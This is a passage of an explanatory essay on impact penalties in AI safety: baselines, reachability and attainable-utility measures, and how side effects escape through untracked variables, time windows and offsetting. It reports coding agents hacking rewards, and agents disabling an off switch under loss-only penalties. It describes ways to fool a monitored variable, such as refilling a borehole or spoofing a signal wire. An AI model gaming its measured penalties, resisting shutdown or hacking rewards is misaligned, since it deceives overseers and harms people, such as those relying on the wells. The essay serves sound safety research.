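# Unmeasured, delayed and offset effects as loopholes in AI impact penalties

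## How an impact penalty is built

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward, and it grows with the agent's measured effect on the world. It is meant to discourage side effects, which are changes the agent causes that are not part of its task. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers also write about it as an "impact regularizer" or "low-impact AI".

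Most proposals model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At every step the world is in some state, a description of whatever the designer's model includes. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, possibly with some chance involved, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward one step away counts nine tenths as much as one now, and a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much. Impact penalties also require a special action, the no-op, which stands for doing nothing.

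### Why designers penalise impact

In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a robot has to carry a box across a room with a vase in its way. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because that is quicker. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment assigns no value to the rest, so an agent will give up a great deal of it for a tiny gain on the task.

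This resembles the frame problem in AI, which McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969 as the difficulty of stating everything an action does not change. Programmers who write automatic checks for today's language-model agents still run into it. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) audits the checkers of two benchmarks, which developers also use as reward in training. In one AppWorld task, an agent sends payment requests to coworkers who owe their share of a dinner. Abrich took a correct run and repeated its last request, and the checker passed it. The checker accepted duplicates in all six tasks built on two templates. WorkArena's form checker, run once after submission, passed all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in an unrequested field. Neither checker passed any run with confirmed missing or wrong work. Abrich designed these edits after reading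 the checkers' code, so the counts don't show how often agents make these mistakes. Adding one count per template made the AppWorld checker reject every duplicate, but such a repair depends on someone anticipating the side effect.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, the model also made a change the user had not authorised. That figure includes ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first. The figure for clear requests is 4.1%, which is the fairer number here. Both figures measure missing permission rather than harm.

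The case for a general penalty, rather than a longer list of specific penalties, rests on two claims by Amodei and colleagues. The first is that side effects are similar across very different tasks, so one solution might work for many of them. Knocking over furniture, for example, is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning. The second is that disruptions tend to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) accordingly splits the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about the environment, and treats a penalty on change as a coarse approximation of the environment part. It is coarse because it also penalizes changes that everyone likes. Amodei and colleagues conceded that such side effects need not be avoided, and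 that the aim is to prevent harm to other people's interests.

### The general formula

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had very powerful systems in mind. Shutting down the internet is one way to filter spam, and they doubted that designers could keep extending a list of forbidden methods as an AI's power grew. They proposed to subtract a penalty R, times a scaling factor μ, from the ordinary goal u. They also wanted u to have an upper bound that the AI could nearly reach without much difficulty, so that no enormous gain on the task could pay for an enormous impact. Later proposals mostly fit one form, which Lindner and colleagues write in essence as follows:

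total reward = r(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the current state and r(s) is the task reward as the designer specified it. The baseline b is the reference state that the penalty compares with s. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between s and b as a number. The weight λ, zero or larger, sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of deviation, and the designer has to tune it.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, pointed out that a designer can choose the baseline b and the deviation measure d separately, and that each choice brings its own faults. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the field in terms of a baseline and a penalty on departures from it, and clarifies that the baseline is a reference for measuring change, not for measuring how well the agent performs.

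Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette to explain why an agent's impact should be penalized rather than banned. A strict rule that the agent must always be able to restore the starting state would forbid breaking eggs, however much someone wants an omelette. Under a penalty, the large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

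### Three baselines

This household example extends one from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). A robot's task is to go to the shop. At the start, the front door is shut, a vase stands in the hall and a slice of toast is on a plate. In step one, the robot opens the door and a resident eats the toast. In step two, the robot leaves without closing the door, and the wind knocks over the vase.

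The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. Three things have changed since then, so the penalty also counts the toast, which gives the robot a reason to interfere with breakfast.

The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The resident would have eaten the toast anyway, so only the door and the vase count. Amodei and colleagues sketched this comparison with a policy under which the robot stands still. Armstrong and Levinstein preferred a world in which the AI never turned on. They imagined sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of interruption, so that such a world was a real possibility. They then compared the likely futures with and without the signal.

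The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced it so that the agent is penalized once for each action, when it acts, and is not penalized for doing nothing. This baseline is the same as the initial inaction baseline after step one, but they differ after step two because the wind would still have broken the vase if the robot had paused in the open doorway.

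| After step two | Door | Vase | Toast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual state | open | broken | eaten |
| Starting-state baseline | shut | whole | on the plate |
| Initial inaction baseline | shut | whole | eaten |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | open | broken | eaten |

An inaction rollout is a simulated future in which the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The designer compares a rollout from the state the agent has reached with one from the baseline state, so if opening a door in step one will make a vase fall in step two, the penalty for opening the door already includes the fall.

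The designer must also choose how far ahead to compare outcomes. Turner and colleagues' planning agents simulated inaction up to the ninth time step and compared the outcomes there. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues instead summed the comparison over all later steps, multiplying the weight by the discount factor at each step. Both penalties have a time window, which ends abruptly at the ninth step in the first case and fades gradually in the second.

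"Doing nothing" also needs a definition, which is less obvious than it sounds. Amodei and colleagues noted that a robot is not being passive if it suddenly stops its motors while holding a heavy box.

### Deviation measures

The simplest measure is a distance over chosen variables. Suppose the designer tracks the door, the vase and the toast, scores each as 0 or 1, and adds up the differences from the baseline. The penalty for the robot's trip is then 3 against the starting state, 2 against initial inaction and, without rollouts, 0 against stepwise inaction. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives the general version as a distance between two lists of numbers, one for the actual state and one for the baseline.

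Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to track millions or even billions of variables that were as unrelated as possible, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time luminosity at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hoped that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. The AI would estimate how likely each combination of values is if it were turned on and if it were not, so nobody would have to measure the variables. Its penalty would be the largest difference between the two probabilities for any combination.

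Such a distance depends heavily on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues mention a spinning fan, which can be represented as either a constant environment or a constantly changing one. The distance also depends on the units. Naiff and Goel relay the case of an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, so that the planets' orbits have shifted a billion years later. If the distance is measured by displaced mass, that shift counts as a far larger impact than the death of every human.

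Reachability measures are based on what the agent could still bring about, so they don't need a hand-picked list of features. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the agent is already in y, 0 if it can never get there, and γ to the power n if the best route takes n steps (an average over n where chance plays a part). An obvious penalty is 1 − R(s; b), which measures the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Any irreversible action raises this penalty to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. In a small simulated grid, Krakovna and colleagues gave an agent a choice between pushing a box into a corner, where it stays forever, and pushing it aside, which made the walk slightly longer. With this penalty, the agent chose the corner under every baseline.

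Relative reachability, their replacement, looks at every state x in the model and averages the losses:

d(s, b) = average over all x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The "max" discards gains, so the penalty counts only states that have become harder to reach. On the box problem, this measure came close to the best possible score with all three baselines.

A four-state version of the household shows the arithmetic. The door is open or shut, and the vase is whole or broken. The air is still, so only the robot changes anything. Opening the door, closing it and breaking the vase each take one step, and the robot cannot mend the vase. In this example, γ is 0.9, the baseline is "shut, whole", and the robot has ended up in "open, broken".

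| State x | R from the baseline | R from the current state | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| shut, whole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| open, whole | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| shut, broken | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| open, broken | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |

The losses add up to 1.9, and a quarter of that gives a penalty of 0.475. If the robot had opened the door and left the vase alone, the only losses would be 0.1 for "shut, whole" and 0.09 for "shut, broken". A quarter of their sum is 0.0475, a tenth of the penalty for breaking the vase. Without discounting (γ = 1), the penalty is 0.5 for breaking the vase and 0 for opening the door, since opening the door then leaves every state as reachable as before.

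Attainable utility generalises this from states to goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals g, and V(s; g) is how well the agent could do at goal g from state s if it pursued nothing else:

d(s, b) = average over all g of |V(b; g) − V(s; g)|

Penalties of this kind are called attainable utility preservation (AUP). Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards at random instead of trying to pick sensible goals. They used thirty by default and found that as few as five were enough to produce careful behaviour in their grid environments. Their explanation is that abilities are connected, so smashing a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, including goals the designer forgot.

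The bars in the formula mean that gains are penalized as much as losses. If the four auxiliary goals are simply to reach each of the four household states, "open, broken" now scores 0.5225 instead of 0.475, because the robot is also penalized for having come closer to that state than the baseline was. Turner and colleagues defend penalizing gains with the example of an agent that expects its operators to switch it off. If it hid, it would keep abilities that it would lose on shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone would not count this against it. Krakovna and colleagues saw the pattern in a grid with an off switch. Under the initial inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. They add that penalizing any change also gets in the way of desirable changes.

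### Tuning the weight

The household numbers also show how λ affects the robot's choice. Suppose the straight route to the shop breaks the vase and earns a reward of 1, a detour round the vase earns 0.9, staying at home earns 0, and the relative reachability penalty applies once, at the end. Both routes leave the door open. If λ is below about 0.23, the robot breaks the vase. Between about 0.23 and 19, it takes the detour. Above about 19, it stays at home, because the penalty for the open door alone outweighs the detour's reward.

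That range is comfortably wide, but nothing guarantees a similar one in other settings. The natural method is to start with a λ so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein thought this unsafe, because a designer might make a million small reductions while the agent still does nothing, and the next one might lead straight to dangerous behaviour. There may even be no safe value, if the mere news that the AI has acted is enough to change the world substantially.

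Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights (λ) between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each environment and kept the one that did best on a score that reflected the designer's true preferences and was hidden from the agent. Nobody has that score to tune against outside a toy environment. Turner and colleagues made the weight somewhat easier to choose by dividing the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, so that the units no longer matter. In their grids, reaching the goal ended the episode and the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal, so it earned 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal. *RLVP* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a training method that penalises rule violations rather than impact. With the penalty and no reward for success, task success fell to zero in every training run.

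### How an effect escapes

With λ set, the agent is penalized for an effect only to the extent that it changes d(s, b), and an effect can fail to change d(s, b) in three ways.

An impact penalty can miss an effect that its variables don't record. If the robot treads mud into a rug and the designer tracks only the door, vase and toast, the mud doesn't change the measured distance. Relative reachability also misses the mud if the states don't include it.

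A side effect may fall outside the time window that the penalty covers. For example, an open door lets damp into the floorboards, which rot by spring, but the rollouts end after nine steps, so the penalty does not count the rot.

One effect may also cancel another. If the robot causes a draught that chills the hall and the robot then turns up the heating, a penalty on hall temperature comes out at zero, even though the boiler burns extra fuel all day.

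## Why a full search finds the effects a penalty leaves out

The robot gains nothing by treading mud into the rug, even if the penalty misses the mud. But an agent that runs a full search chooses the highest-scoring plan from all available actions, including those no human would try. If a harmful plan does the task with less effort and the penalty misses the harm, the agent will prefer that plan to the careful one.

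### A road and a water table

Suppose an agent plans a road between two towns, and the penalty tracks woodland, farmland and housing. Plan A runs straight through a wood and a village. Plan B goes round both, which makes the road longer and more expensive. Plan C takes a short cutting through a hill, where pumps keep the roadway dry by draining the water table that feeds the local wells. The water table is not a tracked variable. Here are some illustrative numbers:

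| Plan | Task reward | Tracked impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: through the village | 10 | 8 | 10 − 8λ |
| B: round the village | 6 | 1 | 6 − λ |
| C: drained cutting | 9 | 1 | 9 − λ |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If λ is below 1/7, the agent builds A. Between 1/7 and 9 it builds C, and above 9 it builds nothing. No value of λ makes it build B, the safe road, because B has the same tracked impact as C and earns 3 points less.

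The agent chooses C at every λ between 4/7 and 9. A designer who hadn't thought of C would expect the agent to build A when λ is below 4/7, the safe road B from there to 6, and nothing above 6. The penalty would seem to work over a wide range, and a cautious designer might pick a weight near the top of it, where the agent actually chooses C. Between 6 and 9, the penalty is so heavy that the agent would rather do nothing than build B, but it still prefers C.

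The penalty can also leave the designer worse off than no penalty. Suppose each unit of tracked impact lowers a plan's value to the designer by 1 point, and dry wells lower it by 12. Plan A is then worth 2, B is worth 5 and C is worth −4. Without a penalty, the agent builds A. With λ at 1, which matches the designer's own valuation of tracked impact, it builds C. The penalty discourages the tracked damage, so the agent switches to a plan with worse damage that the designer left out of the penalty.

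In general, C beats B when

r(C) − r(B) > λ · (d(C) − d(B))

If the two plans have equal tracked impact, the right-hand side is zero for every λ, and the task reward alone determines which plan wins. If C had slightly more tracked impact than B, the designer could choose a λ that makes B win. For example, if the pumping station takes up a field, so that C's tracked impact is 2 and its score is 9 − 2λ, B wins for any λ between 3 and 6. A penalty can therefore protect an untracked variable if plans that harm it also tend to disturb a tracked one. Armstrong and Levinstein relied on such links when they proposed billions of variables.

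### The size of the search

A human engineer might compare twenty routes and never think of pumping out the hill. An agent might compare millions. Suppose that a fraction p of all candidate plans are loopholes that outscore every safe plan, and that the agent draws n candidates independently and at random. Each draw misses the loopholes with probability 1 − p, so all n draws miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the agent finds at least one is

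1 − (1 − p)^n

| Candidates drawn (n) | Loopholes one in a million | Loopholes one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | practically 100% | 99.995% |

When p is small, the chance of finding a loophole depends almost entirely on n times p. A designer who closes ninety-nine of every hundred loopholes moves from the middle column to the right-hand one, but a search a hundred times larger cancels that gain. For the same reason, a safety test with a small search is weak evidence about a large one. If one candidate in a million is a loophole, a test of a thousand candidates finds none 99.9% of the time.

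The formula assumes independent draws, so it can overestimate or underestimate how many candidates a search needs. Real planners usually take a promising candidate and vary it. If each slightly deeper cutting is slightly cheaper, the planner can move step by step towards the drained hill and reach it after far fewer candidates than the formula suggests. But ten million candidates may be a thousand routes, each in ten thousand versions that differ only in details such as kerbs and lamp posts. If the versions of a route are either all loopholes or all safe, this search amounts to about a thousand draws, with a 0.1% chance of finding a loophole.

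The value of p isn't fixed, because a larger search also finds better safe plans, which raises the score a loophole has to beat. It also depends on where the candidates come from. An imitator, which acts as a human demonstrator would, or a quantilizer, which picks at random among the better-scoring actions of such a demonstrator, draws from a pool in which strange plans may be much rarer. An agent that searches exhaustively finds the loophole if there is one, whatever the value of p.

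### Optimising a score that omits something

The road example was written to contain a loophole, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, looked for general conditions under which optimising an incomplete score does harm. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that a human values. The human's utility is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises. A second continuous function, also rising in every attribute, measures how much of the world's limited resources a state requires, and only states within the limit are possible. Each attribute has a lower bound. The human gives a robot a score, called a proxy utility function, that depends on fewer than L of the attributes. The robot then changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as the limit allows. They assume nothing about the robot's route or algorithm.

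Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its lower bound. Suppose the final state left some omitted attribute above its minimum. The robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy score, so the earlier state wasn't the best one. In the road example, the agent has a reason to keep pumping as long as there is water left in the hill and removing it saves any money.

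A world with some attributes at their minimum might still be a good one, so this result doesn't yet prove harm. The second theorem does so under an extra condition. For every utility level u, the states that stay within the resource limit and give the human at least u must form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. One way to meet this condition is through diminishing returns, where adding more of an attribute matters less and less relative to the resources it takes. If the condition holds, then for any u, however low, the robot ends up leaving the human with utility of at most u, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

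The proof reuses the same swap. The set of states that give the human utility of at least u is compact, so some state in it has the highest proxy score. Lowering an omitted attribute in that state and raising an included one produces a possible state with a still higher proxy score. The robot's final state must score at least as high as this new state, so it lies outside the set and its utility is less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the converse, that without compactness a robot can maximise some proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

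"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates the pattern with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values, whose squares can add up to at most 100, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no value can fall below zero. Utility is then 16. As the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four values equal 5. After that, the proxy keeps rising but utility falls, ending at about 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. A designer who checked only the early results would see utility rise and miss the later fall.

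### How far the theorem reaches

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that the second theorem is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because the harm depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. He imagines a world with two features, happiness x and beauty y, in which utility is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Optimizing a proxy that includes only happiness leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of about 4.25. That is a drop from 6 if both features started at 3, but a rise from 4 if both started at 2, in which case the incomplete proxy did some good. If beauty could fall to −3, happiness would reach only about 4.31 and utility would end at about 1.3, lower than either starting point.

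The theorem's compactness condition is too strong because it rules out every utility function with a worst possible value. Surely an incomplete proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Together with the first theorem, this condition implies that fully optimising the proxy leaves the world worse than it was. In the road example, the condition holds if no road, however good, could make up for an empty water table. That is easy to believe, but the same claim about the exact course of a hedge is harder to believe. Whether Actual Balance holds therefore depends on what the designer left out, and anyone who relies on it has to defend it case by case.

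Neth also stresses that these results concern the long run. They give no rate, so they can't show when an agent's work stops being useful and starts doing damage.

An impact penalty doesn't quite fit the model either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy rises with every attribute it includes, whereas a distance penalty lowers the score when a tracked variable moves in either direction. But the swap in their first proof needs only one attribute that always raises the score, and the task normally supplies one. If the penalty tracks neither that attribute nor the one the agent depletes, the agent can raise its reward without increasing the penalty. The bounded goal that Armstrong and Levinstein wanted weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. Draining more water gains the agent nothing once the road carries all the traffic there is, but the agent may drain a good deal before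 then, and the last small improvement is still worth making if the harm it does is never counted.

### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

The same model also gives the best theoretical argument for impact penalties. Suppose the robot can somehow keep every omitted attribute exactly at its starting value, and let the proxy be the human's true utility with those starting values filled in. Then the proxy equals the true utility in every state the robot can reach, so any gain in one is an equal gain in the other. The designer of the road would need to know how good each road is with the water table at its current level, and to be sure that the agent leaves it there, but wouldn't need to know how much the water table is worth.

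This is stricter than an impact penalty, since it allows no change to those attributes. It also avoids the need to choose a baseline. Only the robot changes the world in this model, so keeping an attribute at its starting value is the same as leaving it alone. The two would differ in a house where people also change things, for example by eating the toast.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and unknown, and that it would be difficult to build a robust way to preserve them. Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters, and what nobody can measure may be impossible to hold constant. A designer who could list all the omitted attributes would probably have included them. An actual penalty holds constant only what its deviation measure covers, so the theorem's reassuring result doesn't apply to the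 rest.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered a second remedy, in which the human replaces the proxy at regular intervals. They proved that this can produce steady improvement if the human always includes the attributes that matter most at the moment, the robot doesn't waste resources, and it moves slowly relative to how often the human replaces the proxy. Neth's objection applies here too, because the human must know how much each attribute matters in each new state. In the content example, someone would have to notice that diversity had become scarce before the system used up the rest of it.

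### Why not add the water table?

In the road example, tracking the water table as well fixes the problem with plan C if the added penalty exceeds 3 points. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) accepts that a designer can usually repair a particular failure after identifying it, but argues that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance. The paper's example is a coding agent that runs an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent raises the thresholds that trigger them. This reduces the number of outages but increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout, which the score omits.

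Marklund and colleagues try to quantify how hard it is to specify a safe reward. A very capable agent knows which outcomes it can bring about, but the designer doesn't when writing the reward. Any single good outcome the designer describes will probably turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives. Marklund and colleagues prove that the information in a safe reward must be at least the product of two factors. One grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The other is 1 divided by the highest chance that any single outcome is attainable, so it is at least a million if no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance. Under their conditions, catastrophe comes from the agent's competence, and random behaviour is harmless, much as an untrained humanoid robot would simply fall over.

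A task reward minus an impact penalty is also a fixed score for outcomes, but the result from Marklund and colleagues doesn't show that such a penalty fails. Their proof assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. They name this as a limitation, and although they extend the proof to clusters of outcomes that share the same value, different clusters remain independent. An impact penalty relies on the opposite assumption, that a world close to the baseline is probably about as good as the baseline. The theorem shows how much a designer would have to specify without any such regularity. Whether the penalty fails depends on whether its measure of closeness leaves out something like the wells.

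### What the argument needs

A full search can choose an uncounted harm only if there is one that helps the agent. In a small simulated grid, where the deviation measure covers every state, there may not be one. The real world has many variables that a penalty won't track, but most of them are no use to the agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume this usefulness in their model, where lowering any attribute always frees resources for the others. That assumption is plausible for land, water, money and people's time, but much less so for the rotation of Io, one of the variables that Armstrong and Levinstein suggested tracking. If draining the hill saved nothing, plan C would have no advantage over plan B.

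The agent's model also has to include the loophole. To choose plan C, the agent must know that pumps exist, that they keep a cutting dry and that a dry cutting is cheap. It doesn't need to know anything about wells, so it will choose C even if it is unaware of the harm. Deliberately keeping the agent's model crude is a poor defence because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions to avoid side effects.

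Finally, the loophole has to beat the best intended plan. If C earned 5.5 instead of 9, it would lose to B at every weight, and the original range from 4/7 to 6 would be safe again. A more skilful agent might also find a new safe route that earns 9.5. So greater ability can help the designer, and how often it does is an empirical question.

Coding agents provide some evidence. Their score is usually the share of automated tests that their program passes, which covers only part of what the user wants, though it isn't an impact penalty. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging up to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real use would, and required nothing beyond the written specification. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude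 Code's pass rate was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones with each of three search strategies.

Larger tasks had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. More search didn't close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases became worse.

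Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the designer intended. This use of the term seems too broad. An agent may pass separate tests and fail combined ones because it is a mediocre programmer, and their finding that stronger models have smaller gaps fits this explanation well. The gap still measures how far a nearly perfect score can overstate the quality of the work, which is what matters for a designer who trusts a low penalty.

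*EvilGenie* (2025) also found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked rewards less often. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at a higher rate on ambiguous problems, but the benchmark had only nine of those, compared with 145 unambiguous ones. The results don't show whether hacking is declining or has only moved to harder tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested models on hard tasks, which they solve on some attempts and fail on others, and nearly every model tried to hack the reward. The two benchmarks differ too much to establish a trend. But the road example would predict a move to harder tasks, because a loophole can more easily beat the agent's best honest plan when that plan is poor.

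## Effects on variables the penalty does not track

In the road example, the agent drained the village wells because the designer hadn't listed the water table. The designer could respond by listing far more variables. Armstrong and Levinstein took this idea furthest, proposing billions of variables in a scheme they called "twenty billion questions".

### Twenty billion questions

After choosing the variables, the designer sorts continuous ones such as air pressure into bins. Two possible worlds belong to the same group, or cell, if they agree on every variable. If X stands for the AI being on and ¬X for its being off, the penalty is the largest gap between the AI's two probability estimates for any cell:

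R = max over all cells V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

The grouping is necessary because a complete description of the world would show whether it contains a running AI, so it would have probability zero in one of the two cases. Worlds with and without a running AI can share a cell as long as no variable distinguishes them. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore ruled out the AI's own electricity consumption as a variable but accepted the whole county's consumption, if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from noise.

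Because it uses probabilities, the penalty also hardly penalizes effects that nobody could foresee. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who chooses Alice over Bob partly because the AI served apricots, and her vote decides the election. The effect is large, but the AI couldn't have predicted it, so serving apricots hardly changes its estimate of either candidate's chances.

In a hypothetical example, an AI manages an investment fund, and the designer tracks two variables, the Shanghai stock index and the air pressure in Dhaka. Without the AI, the index is as likely to rise as to fall, the pressure is as likely to be high as low, and the two are unrelated. With the AI, the index has a 90% chance of rising.

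| Cell | AI off | AI on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| index up, pressure high | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| index up, pressure low | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| index down, pressure high | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| index down, pressure low | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

R is 0.20. If the designer had tracked only the index, R would have been 0.40, the gap between 90% and 50%. Adding a variable that the AI doesn't affect halves the penalty, because the same shift in probability is spread over more cells and each cell changes less. Each further variable of this kind halves it again. After twenty more, R is about one five-millionth.

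The designer could raise the weight to compensate, but would have to know by how much. Armstrong and Levinstein allowed for "softer" versions of the maximum, and one candidate is half the sum of all the gaps. It equals 0.40 here with or without the air pressure, and adding a variable can never lower it. The version by Naiff and Goel also avoids the dilution, because it uses the largest change in any single variable rather than in any combination. The main argument for using many variables still holds with either change.

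### Evading every variable at once

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a harmful plan has to satisfy every constraint. Armstrong and Levinstein inferred that outsmarting the designer would rapidly become harder for an AI as more variables were added.

A simple model supports tracking many variables. Suppose a harmful plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disturbing any given variable, independently of the others. The probability that it disturbs none of them is 37% for 1,000 variables and 0.0045% for 10,000. The designer needs only about 4,600 more variables to offset a search a hundred times larger. This is much more effective than closing loopholes one by one, where a search a hundred times larger cancels out the benefit of closing 99% of them.

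The model gives every variable some chance of registering every harm. This is reasonable for an AI that tries to seize a great deal of power, since it would need electricity, materials, money and people's cooperation, and would disturb markets, traffic and the lights at night. Draining a hill, however, has no realistic chance of affecting the rotation of Io or the luminosity at the South Pole, so only variables near the wells help. A billion variables spread evenly over the Earth's land would put about seven in each square kilometre, but these help only if at least one of them, such as the water table, registers dry wells. The designer still has to think of the right kinds of variable, which was the original difficulty. A full search makes matters worse, because among otherwise equal plans it selects the one whose damage affects the variables least.

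An agent can also cause damage while keeping the recorded values unchanged. Even if the designer tracks the water table through the water level in one monitoring borehole, the agent can drain the hill and trickle water back into the borehole to keep its level steady.

Armstrong and Levinstein allowed loose definitions of variables, which makes this easier. They argued that the closing numbers of the stock exchange could be defined as whatever signal arrives along a particular wire, since the comparison uses the same wire with the AI on and off. An agent that controls the wire can then send plausible numbers, whatever has happened to the exchange. Holding billions of variables in this way would take enormous control, but they conceded that an extremely powerful AI might have it. Their penalty was meant to catch the AI before it started to make sweeping changes. The scheme therefore offers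 some protection against an AI on its way to taking over, but very little protection for the people who drink from the wells.

### Tracking the right thing too coarsely

Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant run by an AI that is rewarded for the production rate. Several reactions yield the product, each with a different mixture of waste. The plant's designer tracks waste but measures it badly. The penalty is the mass of waste released, compared with an idle plant, so a kilogram of oxygen counts as much as a kilogram of poison.

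Suppose one reaction earns 11 and releases 5 tonnes of oxygen, while another earns 10 and releases 2 tonnes of toxic waste. Their scores are 11 − 5λ and 10 − 2λ. With no penalty, the agent picks the harmless reaction. Once λ passes 1/3, it switches to the toxic one, and above 5 it shuts the plant. The penalty in the road example treated the safe road and the drained cutting alike, but here it favours the toxic reaction because that reaction releases less mass.

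To fix this, the designer has to split waste into a separate variable for each substance and make a tonne of poison add more to the penalty than a tonne of oxygen. If a tonne of every substance adds the same amount, the total is the same as before the split.

### Leaving the AI's output out

Some gaps are deliberate. A coherent message is strong evidence that the AI was on, so a penalty that covered the message would discourage every useful one. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore proposed to exclude the message, O, from the penalty. A second system sends a random message whenever the AI is off, so that O has some chance, however tiny, of appearing in both cases. The penalty then compares only worlds in which the same message went out:

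R = max over all cells V of |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

Suppose O is the design for the drained cutting, and engineers build it. They would also have built it if the random system had produced the same design, so the wells run dry in both cases and the penalty does not count them. The penalty still counts what the AI does other than through O, such as copying itself to another computer. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged that the message itself could be very dangerous, and that the method only confines the risk to it.

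They also proposed a narrower gap in the penalty. The AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if that stock outperforms all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. When the AI is off, a random choice has a one in a thousand chance of earning the same announcement. The penalty compares worlds in which the owners made the announcement, rather than worlds with the same message. The AI can therefore make the lucky outcome likely without being penalised for it, but any other unusual consequence of its advice still counts. This works only for tasks where people can recognise success and might have achieved it by luck.

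A third design divides one large effect between two AIs. One AI supplies the horizontal coordinate for a laser meant to deflect an asteroid, and the other supplies the vertical. Each AI's penalty is calculated only over worlds in which the other is off, and in those worlds the laser misses whatever coordinate the AI gives. When both AIs are on, the laser hits the asteroid. The design fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other at work, because each would then be acting on an assumption it knows to be false.

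### Weighing the variables

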